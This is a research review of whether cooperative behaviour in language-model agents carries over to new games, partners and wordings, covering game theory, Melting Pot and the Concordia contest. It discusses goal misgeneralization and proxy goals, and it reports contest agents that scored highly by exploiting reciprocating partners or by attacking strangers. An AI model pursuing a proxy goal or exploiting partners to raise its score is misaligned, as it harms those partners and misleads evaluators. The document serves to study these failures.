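# Does Trained Cooperation in Language Agents Carry Over to New Games, Partners and Wordings?

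## What it means for learned cooperation to carry over

A language-model agent is a program that leaves its decisions to a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The program describes a situation to the model in words and treats the model's reply as an action, such as a price offer, a vote or a move in a game. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) observe that developers increasingly deploy such agents where they deal with people and other agents. They add that current benchmarks typically use either fixed partners or wholly competitive games, and so miss situations where self-interest and cooperation both matter. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

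Several research groups have trained or designed agents to bargain in a conciliatory way, and they usually test them on the games they prepared them for. Those tests don't show whether the behaviour persists when the payoffs, the other players or the wording change. *Transfer* means that an agent learned a behaviour in one setting and shows it in another. The new setting is *held-out* if neither the agent nor its designers had access to it before the test.

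### Games in which interests partly agree

Game theorists call a game *mixed-motive* when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a zero-sum game such as chess, by contrast, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. The most studied mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised October 2025), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, before the story about prisoners was added.

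Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player always gets one more point by defecting, since that gives 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point, when each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

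Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the usual letters for the four payoffs: R (reward) when both players cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. They distinguish two motives for defecting. *Greed* is a motive when T is larger than R, because a player gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. *Fear* is a motive when P is larger than S, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives, and two other standard games contain one each.

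| Game | R: both cooperate | T: defect on a cooperator | P: both defect | S: cooperate with a defector | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | greed and fear |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | greed |

In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the cooperative move, and it is best for both if each trusts the other to turn up. In chicken, two drivers steer at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Swerving is the cooperative move, and a crash is the worst result for both.

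These small differences in the numbers change which choice is better for a self-interested player. Let *q* be the probability that the partner cooperates. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns 4*q* points on average and defecting earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above one half. In chicken, cooperating earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*) and defecting earns 4*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is below one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better by one point at every value of *q*. A habit that served an agent well in one of these games can therefore lose it points in another, even if the partner behaves the same way in both.

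All three are social dilemmas. Roughly, a *social dilemma* is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. The exact definition in Leibo and colleagues is a little wider because it accepts fear alone as a reason to defect. It requires R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either greed or fear. The third condition means that two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) describes it as a preference of the group and the others as preferences of the individual. With the payoffs above, the prisoner's dilemma meets the third condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 4.

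Repeating the game also changes which move is best. When two players meet round after round and do not know which round will be the last, a move can be rewarded or punished in later rounds. The best-known rule for such play is *tit-for-tat*, which is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability *p*. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. A player who always defects gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Always cooperating therefore earns more when *p* is above one third.

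Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised and made famous in the early 1980s. He credited its success to four properties: it never defects first, it punishes defection, it forgives a partner who returns to cooperation, and other players can easily predict it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it finished fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament that closely replicated Axelrod's, and that another researcher found the ranking of simple strategies changes with the payoff values, even when the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Long before language models, people who wrote strategies by hand had learned that doing well against one set of opponents does not guarantee doing well against another.

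### Conciliation, reciprocity and exploitability

*Conciliatory behaviour* means seeking agreements that benefit both sides, conceding where that helps, and avoiding needless conflict. A conciliatory bargainer can still refuse to give way, for example by walking away from a partner who offers nothing.

The difference matters because an agent that cooperates unconditionally is easy to exploit. An agent's *exploitability* is how much a partner can gain at its expense by playing selfishly against it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) counts an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative.

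*Reciprocity*, cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not, is the usual defence against exploitation. *SODE* (2026), a work on social behaviour in language-model agents, contains two measures of reciprocity. The first is an agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. It follows an earlier experiment in which people kept cooperating with generous partners and adjusted their behaviour with extortionate ones. The second is the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which both cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after a round in which its partner exploited it. On this second measure, tit-for-tat scores 1, the maximum, and an agent that always cooperates scores 0.

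A high score also has a drawback. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by accident, they copy each other's moves and keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2 points a round instead of the 3 available. Being somewhat willing to forgive an unprovoked defection would fix this, but it would also make an agent slightly easier for a selfish partner to exploit. Designers of conciliatory agents therefore have to choose how forgiving to make them.

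### How agents come by the behaviour

One of the two main ways to change how a language-model agent plays is *fine-tuning*, further training that changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its replies. Fine-tuning often uses *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. The agent acts, the training program returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The designer chooses the reward, which can be the agent's own points, both players' combined points, or a penalty for breaking a norm.

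A *scaffold* is code and prompts that designers wrap around a language model without changing its weights. It might keep notes on earlier rounds, do arithmetic that the model does badly, or prompt the model to list the partner's interests before replying. Smith and colleagues write such an agent as π = LLM(*f*(*o*)). The scaffold *f* turns an observation *o* into text, the model turns that text into an action, and π is the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions.

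The question of transfer also applies to scaffolds, because designers can tailor a scaffold's code to their practice games as easily as training can tailor a model's weights. Smith and colleagues ran a contest in which entrants submitted only scaffolds, and they report that multiple entrants scored markedly higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. They suggest overfitting to the practice scenarios as a possible reason.

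### What a tester can change

A tester can change three things about a game. The first is the *payoff structure*, meaning the points attached to each outcome, which determine which choices are good. The second is the *partners*, who can be copies of the agent, agents from another maker, stubborn defectors or people. Melting Pot, an earlier benchmark for trained agents, separated the rules of a game from its players so that testers could change the partners. The third is the *framing*, meaning the story, labels and wording used to present the game.

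It helps to change the game, the partner and the wording one at a time, because if an agent fails when all three have changed, nobody knows which change caused the failure. But changing the wording can also change the game. Tennant and colleagues, for example, tested their models on a payoff table and also on a story about two friends who share a flat and must each decide whether to clean it or wait for the other to do so. Cleaning together is quick, cleaning alone takes more effort, and if both wait the flat stays dirty. The story gives no numerical payoffs, so the game depends on how the friends rank these outcomes. Someone who would rather live in dirt than clean alone faces a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who would rather clean alone faces chicken, because S is then larger than P. The new wording may therefore have changed the payoffs as well.

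### Four rules that look alike in training

A perfect record in training leaves open what the agent has learned, because many different rules produce the same moves there. Suppose that trainers let an agent play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, against a partner that plays tit-for-tat. The prompt calls the two moves A and B, and A always means cooperate. By the end of training the agent cooperates in every round. At least four rules would give that record:

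- pick the action labelled A;
- always cooperate, whatever the label;
- copy the partner's last move, starting with cooperation (tit-for-tat);
- make the moves that maximise the joint payoff, the two players' points added together.

Under each rule, the agent and its partner earn 30 points each, and more play under the same conditions would never distinguish the rules. Three changes to those conditions distinguish them, one on each of the axes above.

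If the labels are swapped so that A means defect, and nothing else changes, an agent that always picks A defects in every round. It gets 4 points in the first round, but its partner retaliates from then on, so the agent finishes with 13 points and the partner with 9. The other three rules depend on what a move does, so agents following them switch to B and still earn 30 points.

With the labels restored and a partner that defects in all ten rounds, the agent that always cooperates and the agent that picks A each score 0, while the partner scores 40. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round and then defects too, scoring 9 to the partner's 13. The agent that maximises the joint payoff also scores 0. Cooperating is the right choice for its objective because each round against a defector yields 4 points in total if it cooperates (0 and 4) and 2 if it defects (1 and 1).

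Finally, the partner plays tit-for-tat again, and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 8. Defection still dominates, since 8 > 3 > 1 > 0, but 2R > T + S no longer holds, because the players together earn 6 points in a round of mutual cooperation and 8 in a round where exactly one defects. The agent that maximises the joint payoff therefore defects in the first round, cooperates in the second while the partner copies its defection, and keeps alternating, so each player collects 40 points. Agents that follow any of the other rules keep cooperating, and each player collects 30.

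| Rule (points over ten rounds: agent / partner) | Training game | Labels swapped | Partner always defects | Payoff of 4 raised to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the action labelled A | 30 / 30 | 13 / 9 | 0 / 40 | 30 / 30 |
| Always cooperate | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 0 / 40 | 30 / 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 9 / 13 | 30 / 30 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 | 0 / 40 | 40 / 40 |

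Each test distinguishes one rule from the others, and omitting any test leaves two rules indistinguishable. Without the label swap, for example, "pick A" and "always cooperate" lead to the same choices. A real agent may well follow a mixture of these rules, or a fifth rule that nobody listed, so held-out tests can only rule out candidates.

Two findings of Tennant and colleagues show that the example is plausible. When they swapped the meanings of the two action labels after training, their models' behaviour changed, although brand-new labels had made little difference. The model rewarded for the joint payoff cooperated almost always, whatever the payoffs, even in a game where both players would have earned more by defecting.

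Reinforcement learning research explains this with the idea of a *proxy goal*, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines as a goal that leads to similar behaviour in most training situations and to radically different behaviour in some new ones. If the situations that expose the difference are rare in training, an agent with the wrong goal loses almost no reward. In the label example, if one training game in a hundred had its labels swapped, an agent that always picks A would average 29.83 points a game where the unconditional cooperator gets 30. That difference gives the training algorithm very little signal for correcting the goal. If half the games had swapped labels, the average would fall to 21.5. This is consistent with *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where more varied training helped agents to tell the real reward from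 its proxies.

A failed test also needs interpreting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes an agent that acts incompetently outside its training (*capability misgeneralization*) from one that competently pursues a goal nobody intended (*goal misgeneralization*). An agent that keeps cooperating after the payoff rises to 8 might cooperate unconditionally, or it might aim at the joint payoff and fail to notice that taking turns would increase it. The difference affects what to do next, because making the model more capable would probably fix the oversight but could make a wrong goal worse.

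### Three ways to score cooperation

Experimenters report the results of such games in three ways, which can lead to different conclusions. The *cooperation rate* is the share of moves that count as cooperative. The *own score* is what the agent earned, and the *joint score* is what all the players earned together.

Against a partner that always defects, the unconditional cooperator has a cooperation rate of 100%, an own score of 0 and a joint score of 40. Tit-for-tat has a cooperation rate of 10%, an own score of 9 and a joint score of 22. A report that omitted the own score would therefore make the unconditional cooperator look better, although all 40 points in its joint score went to the partner.

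With the payoff at 8, the cooperation rate is misleading in the other direction. A pair that takes turns has a cooperation rate of only 50%, but its joint score is 80, compared with 60 for a pair that always cooperates, and both of its players are better off. However, a joint score of 80 can also come from one-sided play. If the partner never defects, an agent that maximises the joint payoff will defect in every round, because this yields 8 joint points per round instead of 6, and it will finish with 80 points to the partner's 0. Individual scores are needed to distinguish this result from fair turn-taking.

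An agent's own score can be high because it found good agreements or because it exploited its partners. The score also depends heavily on who those partners are, as tit-for-tat's record in tournaments shows, so two agents' own scores are comparable only if they faced the same partners in the same games. A good test reports all three figures and the partners the agent faced.

The cooperation rate also becomes harder to define as games become more lifelike. In a two-move game, it is clear which move is cooperative. Leibo and colleagues studied a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. No action in Gathering is labelled "cooperate", so they measured how often each player used the beam. Their method counts a policy as cooperative if it falls below one threshold on such a scale and as defecting if it falls above another.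 Free-form bargaining in words requires a similar decision about what counts as a concession or a threat, and two teams that decide differently can report different cooperation rates for the same conversation.

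## Melting Pot: trained agents tested with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing how agents behave with partners they have never met. Researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain released it in 2021, and Smith and colleagues later modelled their contest for language-model agents on it. Melting Pot's own agents were small neural networks rather than language models, and they learned from scratch, by reinforcement learning, to act in two-dimensional worlds. Each agent sees the part of the world around it as a colour image of 88 by 88 pixels and chooses to move, turn or use a tool such as a beam. It has to discover the rules by playing.

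Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, proposed testing agents by replacing the other players in a game. Researchers in image recognition train a program on one set of pictures and test it on another, but researchers who trained several agents together had no comparable test. New test games are also harder to produce than new pictures, because each takes about as much work as a new computer game. Replacing the other players creates a new test without a new game, because the other players are part of each agent's environment.

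The world and its rules are the *substrate*, the pre-made players are the *background population*, and the two together make a *scenario*. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios.

### How a test runs

Developers get unlimited access to a substrate and may train on it however they like. They submit a population of agents, called the *focal* agents, which may all be copies of one agent. The testers train the background partners separately, usually by rewarding the behaviour they want. For a partner with more complicated behaviour, they train several simple behaviours and link them with a short program of if-then rules.

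At test time, some agents drawn from the focal population play alongside background partners. The focal agents cannot learn during the test. When they are in the majority, the scenario is in *resident mode*, which usually tests whether the cooperation they developed among themselves continues when a few strangers are present. When they are in the minority, it is in *visitor mode*, which often tests whether they can recognise an established group's customs and fit in.

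Leibo and colleagues justify using both modes with the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In 2021 they also ran a test in which copies of a single agent filled every place. One population that had done well in a chemistry game did worse on this test, because some of its agents had learned specialised jobs that earned rewards only if other agents did the remaining jobs.

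The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, the average number of points that the focal agents collect. For *m* focal agents, it is

R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / *m*

where Rᵢ is the expected total for focal agent *i*. The background partners' points do not count. Agapiou and colleagues chose this measure partly because it works in every game, whereas the sum of all players' points is always zero in a zero-sum game. They suggest recording the partners' points as a secondary measure.

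### Clean Up

In a substrate called Clean Up, seven players earn a point for each apple they pick. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, and stop growing above a certain level of pollution. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it, so each would rather pick apples while someone else cleans. They can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps.

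The scenarios keep these rules and change the company:

| Focal agents | Background partners | What earns the focal agents a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (visitor mode) | 4 altruists who clean whatever the others do | Picking apples and leaving the cleaning to the altruists |
| 4 (resident mode) | 3 free riders who never clean | Cleaning together, then getting back before the free riders have eaten everything |
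| 6 (resident mode) | 1 partner who cleans if at least two others do | Having at least two focal agents clean some of the time |
| 2 (visitor mode) | 5 partners who clean if at least three others do | Getting the cleaning started, then picking apples while the partners keep each other cleaning |

An agent that always cleans the river wastes time when its partners are altruists. An agent that never cleans does well with altruists but earns little reward with free riders, because nobody cleans the river. To do well in both scenarios, an agent has to respond to what the others are doing.

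Suppose that in the second scenario the four focal agents collect 30, 30, 20 and 20 apples and the three free riders collect 60 each. The focal per-capita return is 25, because the free riders' apples don't count. If the focal agents instead used their beams to keep the free riders out of the orchard and collected 40 apples each, their return would rise to 40, however much the free riders lost. In the last scenario in the table, the best plan is to exploit the partners' willingness to reciprocate.

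### Scores on a common scale

A return of 25 might be excellent in one game and poor in another, so Melting Pot's designers rescale it:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest return usually comes from an agent that picks its actions at random. The highest usually comes from an *exploiter*, an agent that trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return. The exploiter practises with partners the other agents have never met, so its return is meant as a rough upper limit.

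The scale can mislead at either end. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to the exploiters' selfish training, which does not suit games that require cooperation. A weak upper limit makes other agents' scores look better than they should. In a game called Coins, the random agent lost many points, which also inflated other agents' scores. If the random agent scored −100, the best agent 5 and an ordinary agent 0, the ordinary agent's rescaled score would be 100/105, or 0.95, although it had achieved nothing. Agapiou and colleagues watched their agents play Coins and saw that none had learned to cooperate, despite high scores.

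### Agents trained to be prosocial

Both versions of Melting Pot included results for ordinary agents, which learned from their own points, and *prosocial* agents, which learned from the group's average points and so had a reason to help others. The prosocial agents scored lower on average, but the result varied by game. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

The 2021 stag hunt results fit the worry about unconditional cooperators. Two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as their selfish counterparts when they played their own population, but scored closer to random with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only cooperative strategies in training, so defectors could exploit them.

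That finding did not hold up in the next version, in which Agapiou and colleagues (2022) tested retuned agents on a larger set of scenarios. Prosocial agents were among the best in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. The simplest of the three training algorithms also moved from last to first, which the team attributes mainly to a component it had added to control the size of the rewards. These reversals are a reason not to draw general conclusions about prosocial training from either set of results.

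### What stays the same in the test

Melting Pot tests agents in the game they trained on, but with partners they did not meet in training. The map, payoffs, colours and available actions stay the same, and the designers assume that agents already know them. Developers train a separate population for each game, which Melting Pot calls a substrate. An agent trained on one substrate may not be able to act in another, because the images and actions can differ.

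A good score is therefore evidence that an agent's behaviour persists with new partners, but not that it would persist with new payoffs. It also doesn't rule out a habit like always picking the action labelled A. In Melting Pot's version of the prisoner's dilemma, players collect coloured resources that stand for cooperation or defection. The colours never change, so an agent could have just learned to collect one colour.

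Reinforcement-learning researchers still use the collection. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), a paper on computer-controlled game characters with different personas, applies one training method unchanged to three Melting Pot substrates, including Clean Up. This tests whether the method works in several games, not whether an agent trained in one game can play another.

### The contest and its winner

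In 2023, researchers from several universities, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation ran a public contest with Melting Pot. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 600 participants. Teams had to submit agents for four substrates: Clean Up, a prisoner's dilemma for eight players, a berry-planting game for sixteen and a game about territory for nine. They could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers prepared another 51 for the final ranking.

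The teams got feedback on part of the final test in advance. In a ten-day practice phase, the organisers scored each team on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and let it change its agents in response, though the teams never saw the partners' code. Of the 23 teams in the final ranking, eight beat the best of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues had trained.

The winning team did not train its agents. It wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate, which the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes. In Clean Up, its agents walked to the west wall and lined up. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to pick apples. A cleaner switched to picking apples if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or had seen enough other players in the water.

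In the territory game, the winning agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam, and treated any neighbour that did not perform it as a stranger. They then tried to capture strangers' walls and attacked strangers within reach. Other teams had similar ideas. One team that used reinforcement learning believed the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone only because they could not easily distinguish the two groups in the images.

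Such strategies score well because teams are ranked only on their focal agents' points. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, with many kinds of partner and in many settings. They chose scenarios in which an agent could do both. But among the top 12 entries, teams with high focal returns often left the background partners with low returns. This was worst among the hand-written entries. In one video, two focal agents eliminate the only stranger and then share the territory.

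The top two teams also ranked highest because of a few substrates and did badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately and used several measures of welfare. They also thought they should have made the scenarios more varied, because the final ones may have been too similar to the public ones. The winning agents coped with partners they had not met, which is what the protocol tests, but in the territory game they did so by recognising their own side and attacking everyone else.

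### Inferring abilities from scores

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest entries to see which cooperative abilities lay behind the scores. They used a *measurement layout*, a statistical model that links an agent's scores to the demands of each task. The organisers had already marked whether each of the 51 scenarios had each of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicate demands and any that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions, teaching, coping with time pressure, playing as a visitor, and dealing with prosocial newcomers.

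The model gives each entry a number between 0 and 1 for each of the seven abilities, written θ, and an eighth number called the *base chance*, written ρ. For each ability, the entry's chance of success is θ if the scenario demands that ability and ρ if it doesn't. The model multiplies the seven chances to get the expected score, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. The observed scores vary randomly around the expected score.

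Consider two invented entries that differ only in their base chance and in reciprocity:

| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Expected score with no demands | Expected score when reciprocity is demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The first expected score is the base chance raised to the seventh power, and the second replaces one of those seven factors with the reciprocity figure. Entry B is twice as good at reciprocity as A and scores higher in scenarios that require it. But if half the scenarios require reciprocity and the others require nothing, A averages 0.61 and B averages 0.45. A would stay ahead until about 85% of the scenarios required reciprocity.

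Tešić and colleagues used a program to search for the values of θ and ρ that would make each entry's scores likely, given the known demands. If an entry's scores fall sharply whenever reciprocity is required, its estimated reciprocity is low. The researchers fitted each entry separately to its average scores over blocks of five episodes, then used the results to predict blocks they had set aside. For most entries the predictions were better than guessing the entry's average, but for several they were poor. The team left out of its profiles any entry for which the model explained a quarter or less of the variation in scores.

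Among the remaining entries, the top scorers were not consistently the most prosocial. They did better on some abilities, but some lower-scoring entries clearly beat some higher-scoring ones on reciprocity and following conventions. The entries barely differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The high scorers differed most clearly in having a higher base chance, so they did especially well in scenarios that made no cooperative demands. Several entries trained with reinforcement learning shared this pattern with the hand-written winner. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

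Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, which makes the corresponding abilities hard to estimate. The model also ignores differences between substrates. Trivedi and colleagues had found that the top two teams relied on a few substrates, so a high base chance might partly reflect skill at a particular game. An "ability" here means getting a high focal score in scenarios that the organisers marked as demanding it. The appendix to the contest report describes focal agents that began cleaning the river to make reciprocating partners join in, then switched to eating apples. Under the model, this could count as skill at reciprocity.

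### Language models in the same worlds

*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model agents in Commons Harvest, a Melting Pot game in which players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. A group that strips a tree loses it for good. The agents used GPT-3.5 for most of their reasoning and GPT-4 to choose actions. Both models had trouble reading a map made of symbols, so the team wrote a program that described each nearby object in a sentence with its coordinates. The agents chose broad actions, such as going to a position or immobilising another player, and knew the rules from the start.

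Mosquera and colleagues told some groups of three agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and assigned the rest no personality. Over ten runs of each, the agents without a personality collected the most apples per agent and the cooperative ones collected the fewest. The cooperative agents rarely attacked anyone, even though attacking was the only way to stop a player who was stripping the trees. The team suggests that the models equated cooperation with not attacking. In another experiment, the agents learned in advance that one player, Pedro, was selfish. The two players without a personality then aimed 86% of their attacks at him.

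Two language-model agents also faced two background partners from Melting Pot that picked every apple they could see and attacked other players. The sides were equal in number, so the game was in neither resident nor visitor mode. The background partners collected more on average, but in half of the runs at least one language-model agent did better than one of them.

The experiment was small and used models that are now old. Nobody had trained the agents to cooperate, so their behaviour came from the models' general training, the scaffold and a few words in the prompt. For language models, the organisers of the Melting Pot contest instead planned their next contest around Concordia, where the agents meet in situations described in words.

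## How the Concordia contest kept its test scenarios hidden

Concordia is an open-source program from Google DeepMind for simulating worlds in which language-model agents talk and act in plain English. Its makers first presented it as a way to simulate people. According to *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), Concordia agents neither learn from rewards nor maximise a utility function. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) describes the aim as behaviour that fits common sense, social norms and the character's own history. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) list testing AI systems among its uses, alongside social science and interactive storytelling. Smith and colleagues used Concordia to test AI systems in a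 public contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large annual machine-learning conference.

### A world run by a language model

Every Concordia simulation has a *game master*, a program that uses a language model to play the storyteller's part in a tabletop game such as Dungeons and Dragons. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. The game master describes what an agent's character can see and hear.
2. The agent combines the description with its memories and writes what the character tries to do or say.
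3. The game master decides what comes of the attempt and writes a statement of what happened.
4. The game master updates its records, such as how many coins each merchant holds, checks that the new values are valid, and moves the clock forward.

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) explains that observations, actions and events are all English text. An agent can therefore attempt anything it can describe, and the game master has to interpret the attempt.

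Melting Pot's rules were ordinary code that worked the same way every time, but in Concordia a language model interprets the rules and can get them wrong. The project's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), list a September 2024 change that made the game master equivocate less often. In mid-November, near the end of the contest's practice period, the developers also fixed a bug that kept some players from seeing the outcome of certain steps. In the contest, another component that relied on a language model converted the outcomes into points, so an agent's score depended partly on how well these models interpreted the text.

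### One small model, many scaffolds

Entrants submitted only scaffolds, and the organisers ran all of them on the same model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They limited how many times an agent could call the model at each step and how long the model's inputs and outputs could be. They also banned outside help during the test, such as databases or plug-ins.

Smith and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because it performed best for its price among the models they tried. Using one model for everyone kept richer teams from buying an advantage and meant that differences in score between agents came from their scaffolds.

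The contest therefore tested whether designed behaviour carries over to new situations. No entrant changed the weights of the model that played the test games, so the results don't show whether cooperation learned through fine-tuning would carry over. A model may not follow a prompt that tells it to "look for a deal that suits both sides", but the prompt's designer knows what the instruction is. Fine-tuning might instead teach a model to respond to a surface feature, such as an action's label, without anyone noticing.

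The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. One team used an automated search to choose the personality traits that its scaffold gave the model, and such a search can pick traits that suit quirks of the practice scenarios, much as training can. The results also apply to one small model from 2024, Gemma 2. A scaffold that makes up for its weak arithmetic, for example, might not help a stronger model.

Each team had to enter a single agent for all the scenarios, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*. This ruled out the approach that had won the Melting Pot contest, which was to use a separate set of rules for each game. A team could still write one scaffold that recognised the game and switched strategies, but the scaffold had to recognise the game from text.

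### What counts as cooperative intelligence

Smith and colleagues developed a more formal version of the Melting Pot contest's idea of cooperative intelligence, which means achieving one's own goals in ways that also promote social welfare.

In their protocol a substrate is a game without rewards. It has a set of possible states, a set of things each player can observe, a set of things each player can do, and probabilities for what happens next. A scenario adds the strategy that the background partners follow and the mode, resident or visitor. In symbols, a scenario is

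G = ⟨E, ρ, m⟩

where E is the substrate, ρ the background strategy and m the mode. The score s(G, π) depends on the scenario and on the focal agent's policy π.

Smith and colleagues want a cooperative agent to do three things:

- resist selfish strategies, so that a few uncooperative players can't spoil cooperation for the rest;
- keep cooperation stable where it already works;
- change its habits only to adopt a better way of cooperating.

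Resident mode tests the first of these when the strangers are selfish and the second when they are cooperative. Visitor mode tests the third. Smith and colleagues took the idea from evolutionary game theory, where researchers study whether a population's way of playing can survive when a few players who behave differently arrive.

The formal protocol scores an agent by the share of players in the scenario who end up playing cooperatively together. The designers classify strategies as cooperative or uncooperative in advance, which avoids having to compare one person's welfare with another's. But the contest ranked agents by their own returns. To connect the two measures, the designers tried to build scenarios in which an agent can do well only by finding gains for both sides. If an agent can profit from a careless partner, a high return no longer indicates cooperation. Smith and colleagues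 acknowledge that the test scenarios contained multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

### The five substrates

| Substrate | Situation | Where interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality show | Contestants play short rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, and talk before they decide | A player can promise to cooperate and then defect |
| Pub coordination | Friends choose a pub for the evening, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Everyone wants company, but they prefer different pubs |
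| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices for several rounds | Both sides want a deal, and each wants a better price |
| Labour collective action | Workers strike or keep working, and the boss raises wages if enough of them strike | A worker who doesn't strike earns a wage today and still benefits from a rise |
| State formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each village has to contribute, and each elder has to keep other villagers on side |

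Most of these tasks require agents to persuade others as well as choose good moves. A worker who strikes alone loses a day's wage and changes nothing, so a useful agent has to talk others into joining.

### Haggling over fruit

The haggling substrate is set in Fruitville. An example with invented prices shows why it is a mixed-motive game. Suppose a seller paid 2 coins for an apple and a buyer can resell it for 5. At a price of *p*, the seller gains *p* − 2 and the buyer gains 5 − *p*. Any price between 2 and 5 leaves both better off, and their gains always add up to 3.

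Suppose each merchant can either give way or hold out. If both give way, they trade at the midpoint, 3.50. If only one holds out, the price moves one coin in that merchant's favour. If both hold out, there is no sale.

| | Buyer gives way | Buyer holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller gives way** | Price 3.50: seller 1.5, buyer 1.5 | Price 2.50: seller 0.5, buyer 2.5 |
| **Seller holds out** | Price 4.50: seller 2.5, buyer 0.5 | No sale: 0 each |

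These payoffs have the same order as in the game of chicken. Let *q* be the probability that the other merchant gives way. Giving way earns 0.5 + *q* on average and holding out earns 2.5*q*, so giving way is better only if *q* is below one third. An agent that always gives way chooses well against stubborn merchants but earns less than it could against accommodating ones. Repeated bargaining complicates this, because others may not want to deal with a merchant who always holds out.

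Three of the four outcomes produce the same joint gain of 3 coins, so here too only the individual scores show who conceded.

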